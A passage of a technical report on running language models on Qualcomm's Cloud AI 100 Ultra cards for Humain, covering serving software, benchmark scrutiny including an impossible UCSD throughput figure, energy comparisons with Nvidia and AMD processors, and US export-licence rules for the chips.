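Speculative decoding is another way to use spare arithmetic capacity. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the guesses are right, the user gets several tokens for one reading of the large model's weights. Reyes, Handa and colleagues (2026), in *Modular and Qualcomm*, used three draft tokens on the Ultra, so each pass yields at most four tokens. They are engineers at Modular, an AI software company, and at Qualcomm, which bought Modular in 2026.

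### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts have to be in memory because the next token may need any of them, but the chips read only the ones the router picked.

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 comes in both types, and Reyes and colleagues got both working on the Ultra. The ordinary version has 31B parameters. The mixture-of-experts version has 26B, of which 3.8B are active for any one token. In MXFP6 the sums for one user are:

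| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 24 GB | 20 GB |
| Weights read per token | 24 GB | 3 GB |
| Limit at 548 GB/s | 23 tokens a second | 185 tokens a second |

The two models need similar amounts of memory, but the limit for the second is eight times higher. Its real advantage will be smaller, because reading the KV cache and passing data between chips take up a larger share of the time when there are fewer weights to read. Batching also works less well, because different conversations need different experts, so a large batch may have the chips reading most of the 20 GB in every round.

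A model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token suits a card with plenty of memory and little bandwidth. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117B parameters, of which 5.1B are active, according to Modular. Its weights would take about 91 GB in MXFP6, which fits on one Ultra, and bandwidth would limit it to almost 140 tokens a second. So a model larger than the 100B Qualcomm advertises could generate text much faster than a dense 70B model.

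### From a published model to a running service

The operator has to turn a model into a fixed program before the AI100 chips can run it. Qualcomm's *Support* page lists three steps: export the model, compile it and run it.

The operator exports the model to ONNX, a standard file format that describes a model as a sequence of mathematical operations. Qualcomm's compiler accepts some other formats, but the company recommends ONNX because the compiler supports more operations in that format. For language models, Qualcomm's Efficient Transformers library automates the export.

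The main risk is that a new model uses an operation or layout that the library or compiler doesn't yet support. The export or compilation then fails, and the operator has to wait for Qualcomm to add support or write the missing part. Number formats can cause errors that are harder to notice. Developers train most current models in bf16, a 16-bit format with a very wide range, which the AI100 doesn't support natively. The chip's own 16-bit format stops at about 65,500, so a model whose intermediate results exceed that may produce nonsense without an error message. Operators can catch this by comparing the output with a reference copy, as Reyes and colleagues did for Gemma 4.

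**Compilation.** The compiler turns the ONNX file into a Qualcomm Program Container, or QPC. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* reports that this can take hours. The operator has to decide before compiling how many conversations to serve at once, how long they can be and how many chips to use, because these numbers are built into the QPC. Changing one generally means compiling again. Qualcomm's *Compute Context Length (CCL)* describes a newer option that puts several context lengths into one QPC, so that short prompts don't take as long to process as the longest ones allowed.

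A finished QPC loads quickly and works on any compatible card, so Humain could compile a model once and copy the file to every server. Qualcomm's *Run vLLM* explains that the software runs in a container, a sealed package whose files disappear when it stops. The typical mistake is to leave the QPC inside the container, so the server has to compile the model again at each restart and the service takes hours to come back after a brief interruption.

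**Serving.** The open-source program vLLM receives users' requests, groups them into batches and sends back the answers. It is widely used on Nvidia and AMD hardware. Qualcomm supplies a patch for it, which Qualcomm's *Build for x86_64* applies to version 0.10.1. By August 2026 vLLM had reached version 0.27.0.

Some of vLLM's normal settings don't work on the AI100. According to Qualcomm's *vLLM* guide, the standard option for splitting a model between processors is unsupported, and vLLM can't limit how much memory the KV cache takes. More importantly, the guide requires operators to set vLLM's memory blocks to the full context length. On other hardware, vLLM gives a conversation small blocks of memory as it grows. With one block per conversation, a 300-token chat reserves as much memory as an 8,000-token one, so shorter chats don't free memory for more users. Modular's software uses small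 blocks, and Reyes and colleagues describe their attention program for small blocks as the first on the AI100.

Other problems are easier to fix. Several copies of vLLM on one server may compete for its CPUs and slow each other down until the operator limits the threads each can use. Qualcomm's *Cross‑Feature Support Matrix* also shows that guided decoding, which forces answers into a set format such as a form or a table, worked with vLLM 0.8.5 but doesn't with 0.10.1. Customers whose software depends on it would have to stay on the older version.

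### Which recent models run

Qualcomm's *Validated Models* list includes Llama 3.3 70B, a 30B mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and xAI's Grok-1. It also includes a 70B version of Jais, an Arabic and English model from Abu Dhabi. Humain's ALLaM isn't on the list, although the two companies may have adapted it privately. The 34B version of ALLaM should fit easily on an Ultra, since it needs about 27 GB in MXFP6. One user could get at most about 20 tokens a second from the card.

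The 1.21.0 release of Qualcomm's *Efficient Transformer Library* added AI100 support for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the InternVL 3.5 series for text and images, and Mistral 3.1 24B. It also added Flux, which generates images, and Wan, which generates video. The gpt-oss models needed a separate fix to work with vLLM on a newer version of Python, a small delay typical of hardware with few users.

New models generally run on Nvidia and AMD hardware sooner than on Qualcomm's. In August 2026 vLLM (2026) supported Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on both from the day of its release, without software changes for the model's architecture. Qualcomm's validated list still has DBRX, released in 2024, and Baichuan2, released in 2023, among the models "coming soon".

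Modular's software may shorten the wait. It lets developers use largely the same code on Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm hardware. Reyes and colleagues report going from starting work on Gemma 4 31B to a live service on the Ultra in under six months, although elsewhere in the same post they give the time as under three. They then added the mixture-of-experts version within days. The 31B model ran about as fast as it did on Qualcomm's existing software, so for now the gain is in convenience. The post appeared in August 2026, six months after Humain's racks arrived, and Humain hasn't said which software it uses.

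### Splitting a model across chips and cards

The operator can split a model that is too big for one chip's 32 GB in two ways. One is a pipeline, in which the first chip holds the first layers, the second holds the next ones, and so on. This needs little communication between chips, but each token passes through them one after another, so only one chip at a time reads weights for a given user. A 70B model would generate at most 2.5 tokens a second for that user.

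Tensor slicing divides every layer between the chips instead. Each chip multiplies its own part of the weights, and all four read from memory at the same time, which is how the card reaches its 548 GB/s. But the chips must combine their partial results before they can continue, usually twice per layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, that means 160 exchanges per token.

Each chip's PCIe link carries about 16 GB/s in each direction, roughly a ninth of its memory bandwidth. When the model generates text for one user, the chips exchange only about 2.6 MB per token in total, so the delay comes mainly from starting and coordinating the 160 exchanges. An 8,000-token prompt requires exchanging about 21 GB, which adds well over a second to the four seconds of arithmetic.

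According to Qualcomm's *Model Sharding* guide, up to 16 chips, or four Ultras, can share a model this way while sending data directly to each other. The April 2024 results suggest that Qualcomm tested the 70B model in this arrangement. At 110 tokens a second and just under 35 milliseconds per token, the system was handling about four conversations at once, so the 16 cards were probably running four copies of the model on four cards each. Four cards should take 25 milliseconds to read the weights. Most of the other 10 milliseconds probably went on communication and reading the KV cache. One user gets nearly 30 tokens a second instead of 7, but occupies four cards.

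Four Ultras have 512 GB of memory, enough for the weights of a model with about 650B parameters in MXFP6. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is far larger, so an operator would have to combine slicing with a pipeline across several groups of cards, or choose a smaller model.

Sending data directly between cards requires a PCIe switch and some preparation. The operator also writes a small file that lists the chips and the connections between them. According to Qualcomm's *MDP Load Partition Configuration*, if the file doesn't specify a connection, the data goes through the server's main processor and memory. The model then runs more slowly but still gives correct answers, so a missing connection is easy to overlook. Very large models may also exhaust the server's memory on that route, so Qualcomm recommends at least 1 TB of memory and 32 processor cores for them.

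Direct traffic also carries a security risk. To allow it, Qualcomm's installer turns off ACS, a PCIe feature that can stop devices on the same switch from reaching each other without a check. Humain sells computing to outside customers, so it would have to be careful about putting two of them on one server.

Operators can also use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, since the two stages have different needs. Qualcomm's *Disaggregated Serving Support with vLLM* includes an example with a 1B Llama model, using 16 chips for reading and eight for writing. A single request got its first token after 18 milliseconds, but with five requests at a time, the average wait was 3.4 seconds. The setup handled only one conversation at a time (a batch size of one), and each answer took about 0.9 seconds to write, so a new request usually had to wait for four others. A long wait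 for the first token followed by fast writing therefore suggests that the batch size is too small. Increasing it requires recompiling the model.

### Running the racks

On one server, an administrator can check the cards with a command-line tool. If a card shows "Status: Error", it may not have finished starting, the user may lack permission, or the operating system may be unsupported. Qualcomm suggests resetting the chip. This process is manageable for eight cards but hardly practical for 1,024, especially because one failed chip stops every other chip running the same copy of a model.

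Qualcomm sells its AI Infrastructure Management Suite for whole racks. Qualcomm's *Building AI inference that scales* (2026), written for the MWC trade fair about a week after Amin's announcement, described the suite as something Humain "is deploying now in data centers". The AI200 racks were not due until later that year, so Humain was presumably installing the suite on its AI100s.

Qualcomm's *Automation-driven software that simplifies systems* describes the suite's three main jobs. The suite sets up new servers and racks from tested configurations, so staff needn't prepare each one by hand. It monitors hardware health and model speed through standard interfaces that most data centres already use, and raises alerts. It also assigns work to suitable chips based on the response times the operator has promised its customers, and can coordinate separate groups of chips for reading and writing.

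Qualcomm's *vLLM Deployment using Kserve* describes how an operator can start more copies of vLLM automatically as requests increase. This works only if the QPC has been compiled in advance, because a new copy that first had to spend hours compiling would start too late to handle the extra requests. Qualcomm's page on the suite now refers only to Dragonfly hardware. Neither company has published figures on how well the suite works in Humain's data centre.

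## Checking the claims about speed and energy use

In its April 2024 performance sheet, Qualcomm described the Cloud AI 100 as leading "in all inference performance metrics", including performance per watt. The sheet gives speeds for the Ultra but no power measurements and no results for competitors' chips. The main outside test of the card on language models is in the UCSD paper *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters*. The paper's first version contains at least one impossible speed, and a later version reverses one of its main results.

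### The first UCSD results

The first version, from July 2025, compared the Ultra with Nvidia's A100 and H200 and AMD's MI300A. The team used the serving program vLLM to run 15 open models with 117 million to 90 billion parameters. Each model received between 32 and 256 requests at once.

The team ranked the processors by throughput per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per watt is the same as tokens per joule. A card that generates 300 tokens per second while drawing 150 watts produces 2 tokens per joule. The measure does not account for how long users wait, so a slow card can score well if it draws little enough power.

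The Ultra beat its rivals on Llama 3.1 8B and did well on most of the smaller models. On Llama 3.3 70B it came slightly behind an Nvidia processor. The authors thanked Qualcomm for hardware and technical guidance. Such help is normal in this kind of research, but it means the test was not fully independent. It also makes it less likely that the team set the cards up badly.

### Why 4,528 tokens a second is impossible

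The first version credits a single Ultra with 4,528 tokens a second on a 70B model. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so the card would have needed

2 × 70 billion × 4,528 ≈ 634 trillion operations a second, or 634 TFLOPS.

A rate of 634 trillion operations a second would exceed the Ultra's 16-bit peak of about 290 TFLOPS but fit under its 8-bit peak of 870 TOPS. The paper doesn't state what precision the team used, but the memory is too slow in either case. With the weights in MXFP6, the card can read the whole model about 10 times a second, which limits 256 simultaneous requests to at most about 2,550 tokens a second. Reading the conversations' own working memory would lower that limit further.

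Qualcomm's best published figure for a 70B model is also far lower, at about 356 tokens a second per card with 64 conversations. Its sheet says that "advanced optimization techniques" could raise performance up to fourfold. A fourfold gain would bring the card to about 1,425 tokens a second, less than a third of the UCSD figure.

One of the paper's A100 results also exceeds that processor's peak, so the fault is probably in the measurement rather than in anything specific to Qualcomm's card. The team may have counted tokens wrongly, though this is conjecture. Counting the prompt's tokens along with the answer's wouldn't explain the excess by itself, because a model does about the same arithmetic per token for both. It could explain the excess if many requests shared a prompt and the software reused the stored results, because the benchmark would then count tokens that the card had never processed.

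The power readings are also odd, because the paper gives 278 to 294 watts for one card with a TDP of 150 watts. The model may have been running on two cards, but halving the speed still leaves 317 TFLOPS per card, which is above the 16-bit peak.

Double counting is another possibility. According to Qualcomm's *System management* guide, its monitoring tool lists each chip as a separate device but reports power for the whole card. A script that added the readings for two chips on the same card would report twice the true power. Half of 278 to 294 watts is 139 to 147 watts, about what a busy Ultra should draw.

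### The revised results

The UCSD team has since revised the paper. The new version covers 12 models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, and compares the Ultra only with A100s, in groups of four and eight. The table shows the paper's results for eight cards of each kind, with the Ultra's best results first. AWQ is a method of compressing a model's weights, usually to 4 bits.

| Model | Eight A100s: tokens/s | Eight A100s: watts | Eight Ultras: tokens/s | Eight Ultras: watts | Ultra's tokens per joule (A100 = 1) |
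|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.2 8B | 636 | 2,493 | 821 | 1,156 | 2.78 |
| GPT-2 | 5,226 | 2,410 | 6,976 | 1,216 | 2.65 |
| Nemotron 70B | 104 | 2,983 | 48 | 1,191 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 104 | 2,935 | 33 | 1,171 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 2,621 | 77 | 1,143 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 190 | 2,752 | 39 | 1,093 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B, AWQ | 500 | 2,727 | 111 | 1,164 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AWQ | 170 | 2,210 | 36 | 1,103 | 0.42 |
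| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 1,348 | 2,394 | 195 | 1,125 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B (first entry) | 1,438 | 1,999 | 176 | 1,122 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B (second entry) | 736 | 2,150 | 76 | 1,012 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 1,357 | 2,481 | 77 | 1,052 | 0.13 |

The Ultra now wins on three of the 12 entries. Llama 3.1 8B was a clear win in the first version and is now its worst result, although the new test used a compressed copy of the model. The power figures now look right, at 127 to 152 watts per card.

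The 70B speeds have fallen to between 4 and 6 tokens a second per card. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B is 4.5, almost exactly a thousandth of 4,528. The first version may therefore have had a misplaced decimal point or a mix-up of units, but the match could also be a coincidence.

The revised paper's headline comparisons are accurate but easy to misread, because they compare power without accounting for speed. In the first, one Ultra runs a 70B model on 148 watts, 20 times less power than the 2,983 watts used by eight A100s. But the Ultra writes 6 tokens a second and the A100s write 104, so it uses a twentieth of the power to write about a seventeenth as many tokens. In the second, a single AI100 chip uses 36 watts, 35 times less than the 1,246 watts used by four A100s. These wattages match the Granite 8B results, where one chip writes about 26 tokens a second and four A100s write 318, so the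 chip uses about 2.8 times less energy per token.

The team also split small models across four A100s. An 8B model takes 16 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a single A100, even the smaller 40 GB version. When the model is split, all four processors draw power and spend time exchanging results. Running a separate copy on each would normally give a higher total speed, so the small-model results probably understate the A100's performance.

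A different reason the Ultra's numbers may be too low is that the team seems to have tested it with little or no batching. The revised figures for 70B models, 4 to 6 tokens a second, are close to the 7 that Qualcomm measured for a single user. If the team compiled the models for one conversation at a time, any further requests had to wait.

Granite seems to have been an exception. With one conversation per copy of an 8B model in MXFP6, memory bandwidth limits eight Ultras to about 700 tokens a second in total. Granite reached 821, so at least some of its conversations must have shared reads of the model's weights. DeepSeek-Llama 8B, which is about the same size, reached only 195. On the A100s, DeepSeek-Llama was twice as fast as Granite. The comparison with the A100s shouldn't differ ninefold between models of about the same size, from 2.78 for Granite to 0.31 for DeepSeek-Llama, unless the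 settings differed.

The eight-card totals are also partly calculated. The team measured one copy of a model, multiplied its speed by the number of copies that would fit on the eight Ultras, and assumed the copies would share the work perfectly. It likewise doubled the results of models tested on four A100s. This was convenient because users of the shared cluster reserve the Ultras' 32 chips one by one, according to the National Research Platform's *Cloud AI 100* guide. The multiplication leaves out other limits of a full server, such as its CPUs and the cards' cooling.

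The revised version is still much more believable than the first because none of its Ultra speeds is physically impossible. It is decent evidence that a researcher who sets up vLLM on these cards may get poor speeds, even with Qualcomm's engineers helping to debug the system. It doesn't show the best performance a well-tuned Ultra can reach.

### MLPerf, 2021 to 2024

The AI100's reputation for efficiency comes mainly from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks organised by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests themselves under common rules and submit the results. Some also submit power measurements for the whole server.

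In 2021 Qualcomm reported that the AI100 beat Nvidia's A100 in performance per watt "by a large margin". For the April 2023 round, Qualcomm (2023) again claimed the lead in power efficiency. The Times of San Diego, apparently writing about that round, reported that Qualcomm beat Nvidia on two of three efficiency measures.

Qualcomm's *Cloud AI 100 MLPerf 2.1 Inference performance* (2022) shows that the same card's efficiency varies with the server it runs in. On RetinaNet, a model that finds objects in photographs, a server with eight one-chip Pro cards processed 1,436 images a second. The whole server drew 568 watts, less than the cards' combined TDP of 600 watts, so it processed 2.5 images per joule. That was over a quarter more than a Dell server with four of the same cards, which processed 2.0 images per joule.

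The chips were also slower and less efficient when they had to meet deadlines. In MLPerf's "offline" test, where all the images are available at the start, an 18-card machine processed 3,152 images a second. In the "server" test, where requests arrive at random and the system has to answer within a time limit, it processed 2,210 a second and its efficiency was a fifth lower.

The Ultra first appeared in early 2024. In AIwire's *MLPerf Inference 4.0 Results Showcase GenAI; Nvidia Still Dominates* (2024), Qualcomm reports that a server with 16 Ultras classified 902,000 images a second with ResNet-50, at 275 images per joule. The Ultras reached 5.2 images per joule on RetinaNet, about twice the best 2022 figure. Qualcomm entered them in the preview category, for hardware not yet generally available. KRAI, a British benchmarking company that had worked with Qualcomm for three years, supplied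 the tuned software.

These are good results, but ResNet-50 is a small model that fits in the chips' own memory. It needs roughly 8 billion operations per image, so each Ultra was sustaining about 460 TOPS, more than half its 8-bit peak. In Qualcomm's batched test of a 70B language model, each card did only about 50 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic, a sixth of its 16-bit peak. An efficiency lead on image classification is therefore weak evidence of a lead on chatbots.

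MLPerf added a 70B model, Llama 2, in that round. Qualcomm's statement gives results for ResNet-50, RetinaNet and the small language model BERT, and mentions an entry for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, but includes nothing for Llama 2. An Nvidia director told AIwire that Intel's Gaudi 2 was the main rival accelerator on that test. Qualcomm may have had practical reasons for not entering, but the Ultra was left without an MLPerf score on the task the company was selling it for.

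insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) does not list Qualcomm among the submitters to the next round, though KRAI and other Qualcomm partners took part. For the April 2026 round, Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* lists accelerators only from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. By then the suite included DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that would need at least five AI100 Ultras. Nvidia's largest system runs it at about 2.49 million tokens a second, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

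### Newer Nvidia and AMD processors

The A100 dates from 2020, so outperforming it would not show that the Ultra was a good choice in 2026. Several recent studies have measured the energy use of newer processors, but none includes the Ultra.

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) comes closest to the UCSD measure. A team at a university computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, ran Llama 3 8B on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI300X, varying each processor's power limit. The team divided speed by the sum of the processor's power and a share of a fixed 100 watts for the rest of the machine. The figures for these three processors in the next table come from that formula, assuming that each processor draws exactly its limit.

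The table also includes results from Qualcomm's April 2024 batched tests, divided by the Ultra's TDP, and a 70B result for 72 GB300 processors from NVIDIA's *AI Inference* page. That page has no power figure, so the calculation uses the GB300's rating of up to 1,400 watts.

| Processor and conditions | Model | Tokens/s per card or processor | Watts used in the calculation | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
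| AI100 Ultra, 128 tokens in and out | Llama 7B | 2,875 | 150 | 19 |
| AI100 Ultra, 2,048 tokens in and out | Llama 7B | 456 | 150 | 3.0 |
| H100, limited to 300 W | Llama 3 8B | 1,473 | 325 | 4.5 |
| H100, limited to 700 W | Llama 3 8B | 2,191 | 725 | 3.0 |
| H200, limited to 700 W | Llama 3 8B | 2,418 | 725 | 3.3 |
| MI300X, limited to 750 W | Llama 3 8B | 1,850 | 775 | 2.4 |
| AI100 Ultra, 128 tokens in and out | Llama 70B | 356 | 150 | 2.4 |
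| GB300, MLPerf benchmark | Llama 2 70B | 15,650 | 1,400 | 11 |

These results do not establish a ranking. The Ultra's score on the 7B model falls from 19 to 3 when the texts get longer, moving it from far ahead of the H100 to level with it or behind. The number of requests handled at once also differs between tests. NVIDIA lists 18,370 tokens a second per processor for Llama 3.1 8B in the 2025 MLPerf rounds, over seven times the H200's speed in the Erlangen test. Newer hardware explains some of that gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

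Even so, in the 70B rows, the GB300 produces nearly five times as many tokens per joule as the Ultra. The fourfold software gain Qualcomm has promised would close most of that gap, but the company has published no 70B test showing it. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, achieved up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in the September 2026 round, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page.

The H100's two rows also show that efficiency depends partly on the power limit. Lowering the limit from 700 to 300 watts cuts speed by a third and raises tokens per joule by half. Qualcomm made a similar trade by running the Ultra's four chips at a low clock speed. An operator with H100s can lower the power limit with a command and raise it again when demand is high.

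Comparing processors by TDP introduces another bias. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight platforms and found that Nvidia's A100 and H100 typically draw only 45 to 60% of their TDP while writing an answer, whereas AMD's MI300X and the specialised machines from Cerebras and SambaNova draw 75 to 100%. The Ultra drew 127 to 152 watts in the revised UCSD results, which puts it in the second group. Calculations from specification sheets can therefore overstate the power Nvidia's processors use while writing an answer by a factor of almost two.

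Some evidence supports the idea behind the AI100, that a chip built for inference can save energy. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) scores processors by the quality of a model's answers relative to the energy used. Nvidia's B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient per joule as an Apple laptop chip, and SambaNova's SN40L, an accelerator designed for AI models, was 6.5 to 7.4 times as efficient. But Golden and colleagues found that the best platform depended on batch size, text length and model size. They also found that SambaNova, Cerebras and Intel Gaudi accelerators drew 10 to 60% more power when idle than ordinary graphics processors, so a specialised machine that is idle for half the day can lose much of its advantage.

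### What an operator should measure

Humain could settle most of this with one server of Ultras, one server of a rival's processors and a day's log of real requests.

Both servers should run the model that customers will use, such as the 34B version of ALLaM. The operator should record how many bits each server uses for the weights and for the arithmetic, and should check the answers as well as the speed, since heavier compression can speed up a model but make its answers worse. The prompts should come from the log and keep their real lengths. The operator should separately count prompt tokens, answer tokens and any tokens the software reuses from a cache. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) offers a way to match power readings to the stages of reading the prompt and writing the answer, which would show whether long prompts or long answers use most of the energy.

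The operator next sets a limit on response time, for example two seconds to the first word and 15 tokens a second after that. The operator then adds simultaneous requests until the server misses the limit, and records the throughput just before that point. The choice of limit greatly affects the measured throughput. On SemiAnalysis's public benchmark tracker, a GB300 running a large Qwen model produces 53,073 tokens a second when each user gets 108 tokens a second, and 30,082 when each user gets 148.

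Power figures should come from a meter on the server's supply, not from the card's own monitoring tool. Qualcomm's ResNet-50 result implies about 3,280 watts for a server with 16 AI100 Ultra cards, or 205 per card, if its speed and efficiency figures come from the same run. At that power, the 5,700 tokens a second from Qualcomm's test of a 70B model would be about 1.7 tokens per joule, or 0.16 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. Using only the cards' TDP as the power figure would give 2.4 tokens per joule. The meter should also run during quiet hours, because idle servers still draw power.

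Finally, the operator should check the result against the card's peak speed at the precision used and against its memory bandwidth, as with the figure of 4,528 tokens a second in the first UCSD version.

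## Whether the chips need a US export licence

A chip's peak speed also helps determine whether its maker needs a US export licence to ship it to Saudi Arabia. US export rules certainly cover the AI100 at the speed Qualcomm advertises for the Pro card. At the Ultra's lower clock speed, whether they cover it depends on the chip's area, which Qualcomm's specification tables don't list. Even if the rules cover the chip, Qualcomm may have been able to use an exception instead of applying for a licence.

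### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods whose export it controls. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers the cards and computers that contain them. This report uses the wording of 3A090 from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that took effect that February.

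The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = TOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

A chip that does 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It accounts for small, fast chips that a buyer could combine to match the performance of a large one.

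BIS has sorted chips into two paragraphs, .a for the more powerful and .b for the less powerful, since the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

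Chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The AI100 doesn't qualify for this exemption because Qualcomm markets it for data centres.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS puts countries into lettered groups, and chips in paragraph .b need a licence for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, a group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Chips in paragraph .a needed a licence for the same three groups until January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule. Exports of these chips to Saudi Arabia needed a licence both before and after the extension, so whether the rule is enforced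 makes little difference to Humain.

### The AI100's numbers

The TPP formula adds up the processing units "on the integrated circuit", so it applies to a chip and not to a card. Each of the four separate chips on an Ultra card therefore counts alone, although together they reach 870 TOPS, or 6,960 TPP, well above 4,800. A card falls under 4A090 only if a chip on it meets the limits in 3A090. The test therefore doesn't depend on the size of Humain's order or on whether its 1,024 accelerators are chips, cards or servers.

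The table shows how large each version of the chip would have to be to fall under each paragraph. It uses Qualcomm's 8-bit speeds, which give a higher TPP than the 16-bit ones.

| Chip | TOPS | TPP | In 3A090.a if the area is | In 3A090.b if the area is | In neither if the area is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI100 Ultra | 217.5 | 1,740 | up to 294 mm² | 294 to 544 mm² | over 544 mm² |
| On the Pro | 375 | 3,000 | up to 507 mm² | 507 to 1,875 mm² | over 1,875 mm² |
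| On the AI 080 Ultra | 154.5 | 1,236 | – | – | any size |

The Pro's chip can't be large enough to avoid the licence requirement. It would need more than twice the area that standard chipmaking machines can print at a time, which is at most about 858 mm². The Ultra's chip could in principle be large enough, but it would have to take up nearly two-thirds of that maximum. A chip that size would be expensive, and each card has four, so a smaller chip seems more likely.

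It is also doubtful whether Qualcomm could use the 1,740 figure. BIS asks for the highest speed "theoretically possible" and assumes that this is the highest speed the manufacturer claims for the chip. If BIS treats the Ultra's chips as the Pro's chips running at a lower clock speed, the TPP is 3,000, or 3,200 based on the 400 TOPS on Qualcomm's product page. If Qualcomm sells the Ultra's chip as a separate part that can't run faster, 1,740 is easier to defend. BIS's wording seems to favour the higher number.

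It is still unclear which paragraph covers the AI100, and whether it needs a licence may depend on this. The entry allows two licence exceptions, NAC and ACA, for data centre chips in paragraph .b but not for those in paragraph .a. ACA is the one intended for destinations such as Saudi Arabia, and it lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the buyer has no Chinese parent company and the other conditions are met. With a TPP of 3,000, an AI100 of 500 mm² would need a licence, while one of 510 mm² could probably be exported without one. An accurate measurement of the chip and Qualcomm's own classification of it would show which paragraph applies.

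The AI 080 Ultra, the version with half the cores, is below every threshold at its advertised speed. If Humain received that card under the AI100 family name, Qualcomm probably needed no licence. Core42 used the same card in its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), possibly in part because of the export rules.

### What changed during 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed related rules several times in 2026, but the official summaries of those changes don't mention any change to the thresholds in 3A090. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports to China itself, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200. The AI100 is far below both limits. The exporter has to show,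 among other things, that American customers won't face delays and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese company's data centre in Riyadh would have a harder time getting AI100s than one in Shanghai.

There was some confusion about the Diffusion Rule in May. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule and couldn't formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. BIS then clarified that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still need a licence wherever they are. Humain's owners are both Saudi, so this doesn't apply to Humain itself.

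The largest change took effect on 19 November 2026, nine months after the delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. The earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 are back in place, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm adds that the bureau kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, so a chip from an Asian factory can still need a US licence if American technology was used to make it.

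The same rule covers renting out computing power, which BIS had concluded in 2009 was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When Humain's racks arrived, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a controlled chip could therefore still rent one in a third country. A data centre now needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

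If Humain has 1,024 Ultra cards, their 4,096 chips add up to 7.1 million TPP at the Ultra's clock speed and 12.3 million at the Pro's. These racks alone would therefore cross the limit only if BIS used the higher figure and Humain rented nearly all of phase one to Chinese customers. But the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and far fewer of Humain's Nvidia processors would reach it. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 TFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, or 60,000 TPP each, so 200 of them would reach the limit.

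### The November 2025 authorisations

The only publicly known US approval that might cover the Qualcomm shipment came three months before it. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* of 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports to Humain and to G42, the Abu Dhabi group that owns Core42. Each could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s.

The statement doesn't mention Qualcomm, so it doesn't confirm that the allowance includes its cards. However, Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the allowance as an amount of computing power, and the word "equivalent" suggests that chips from other makers could count towards it. If the Commerce Department measures equivalence in TPP, 1,024 Ultra cards would count as about 120 GB300s, or a third of one per cent of Humain's allowance.

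No licence specifically for the February shipment is publicly known. This is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because US law keeps individual licence applications confidential. Qualcomm could have shipped under a confidential licence, Humain's general allowance or the ACA exception, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

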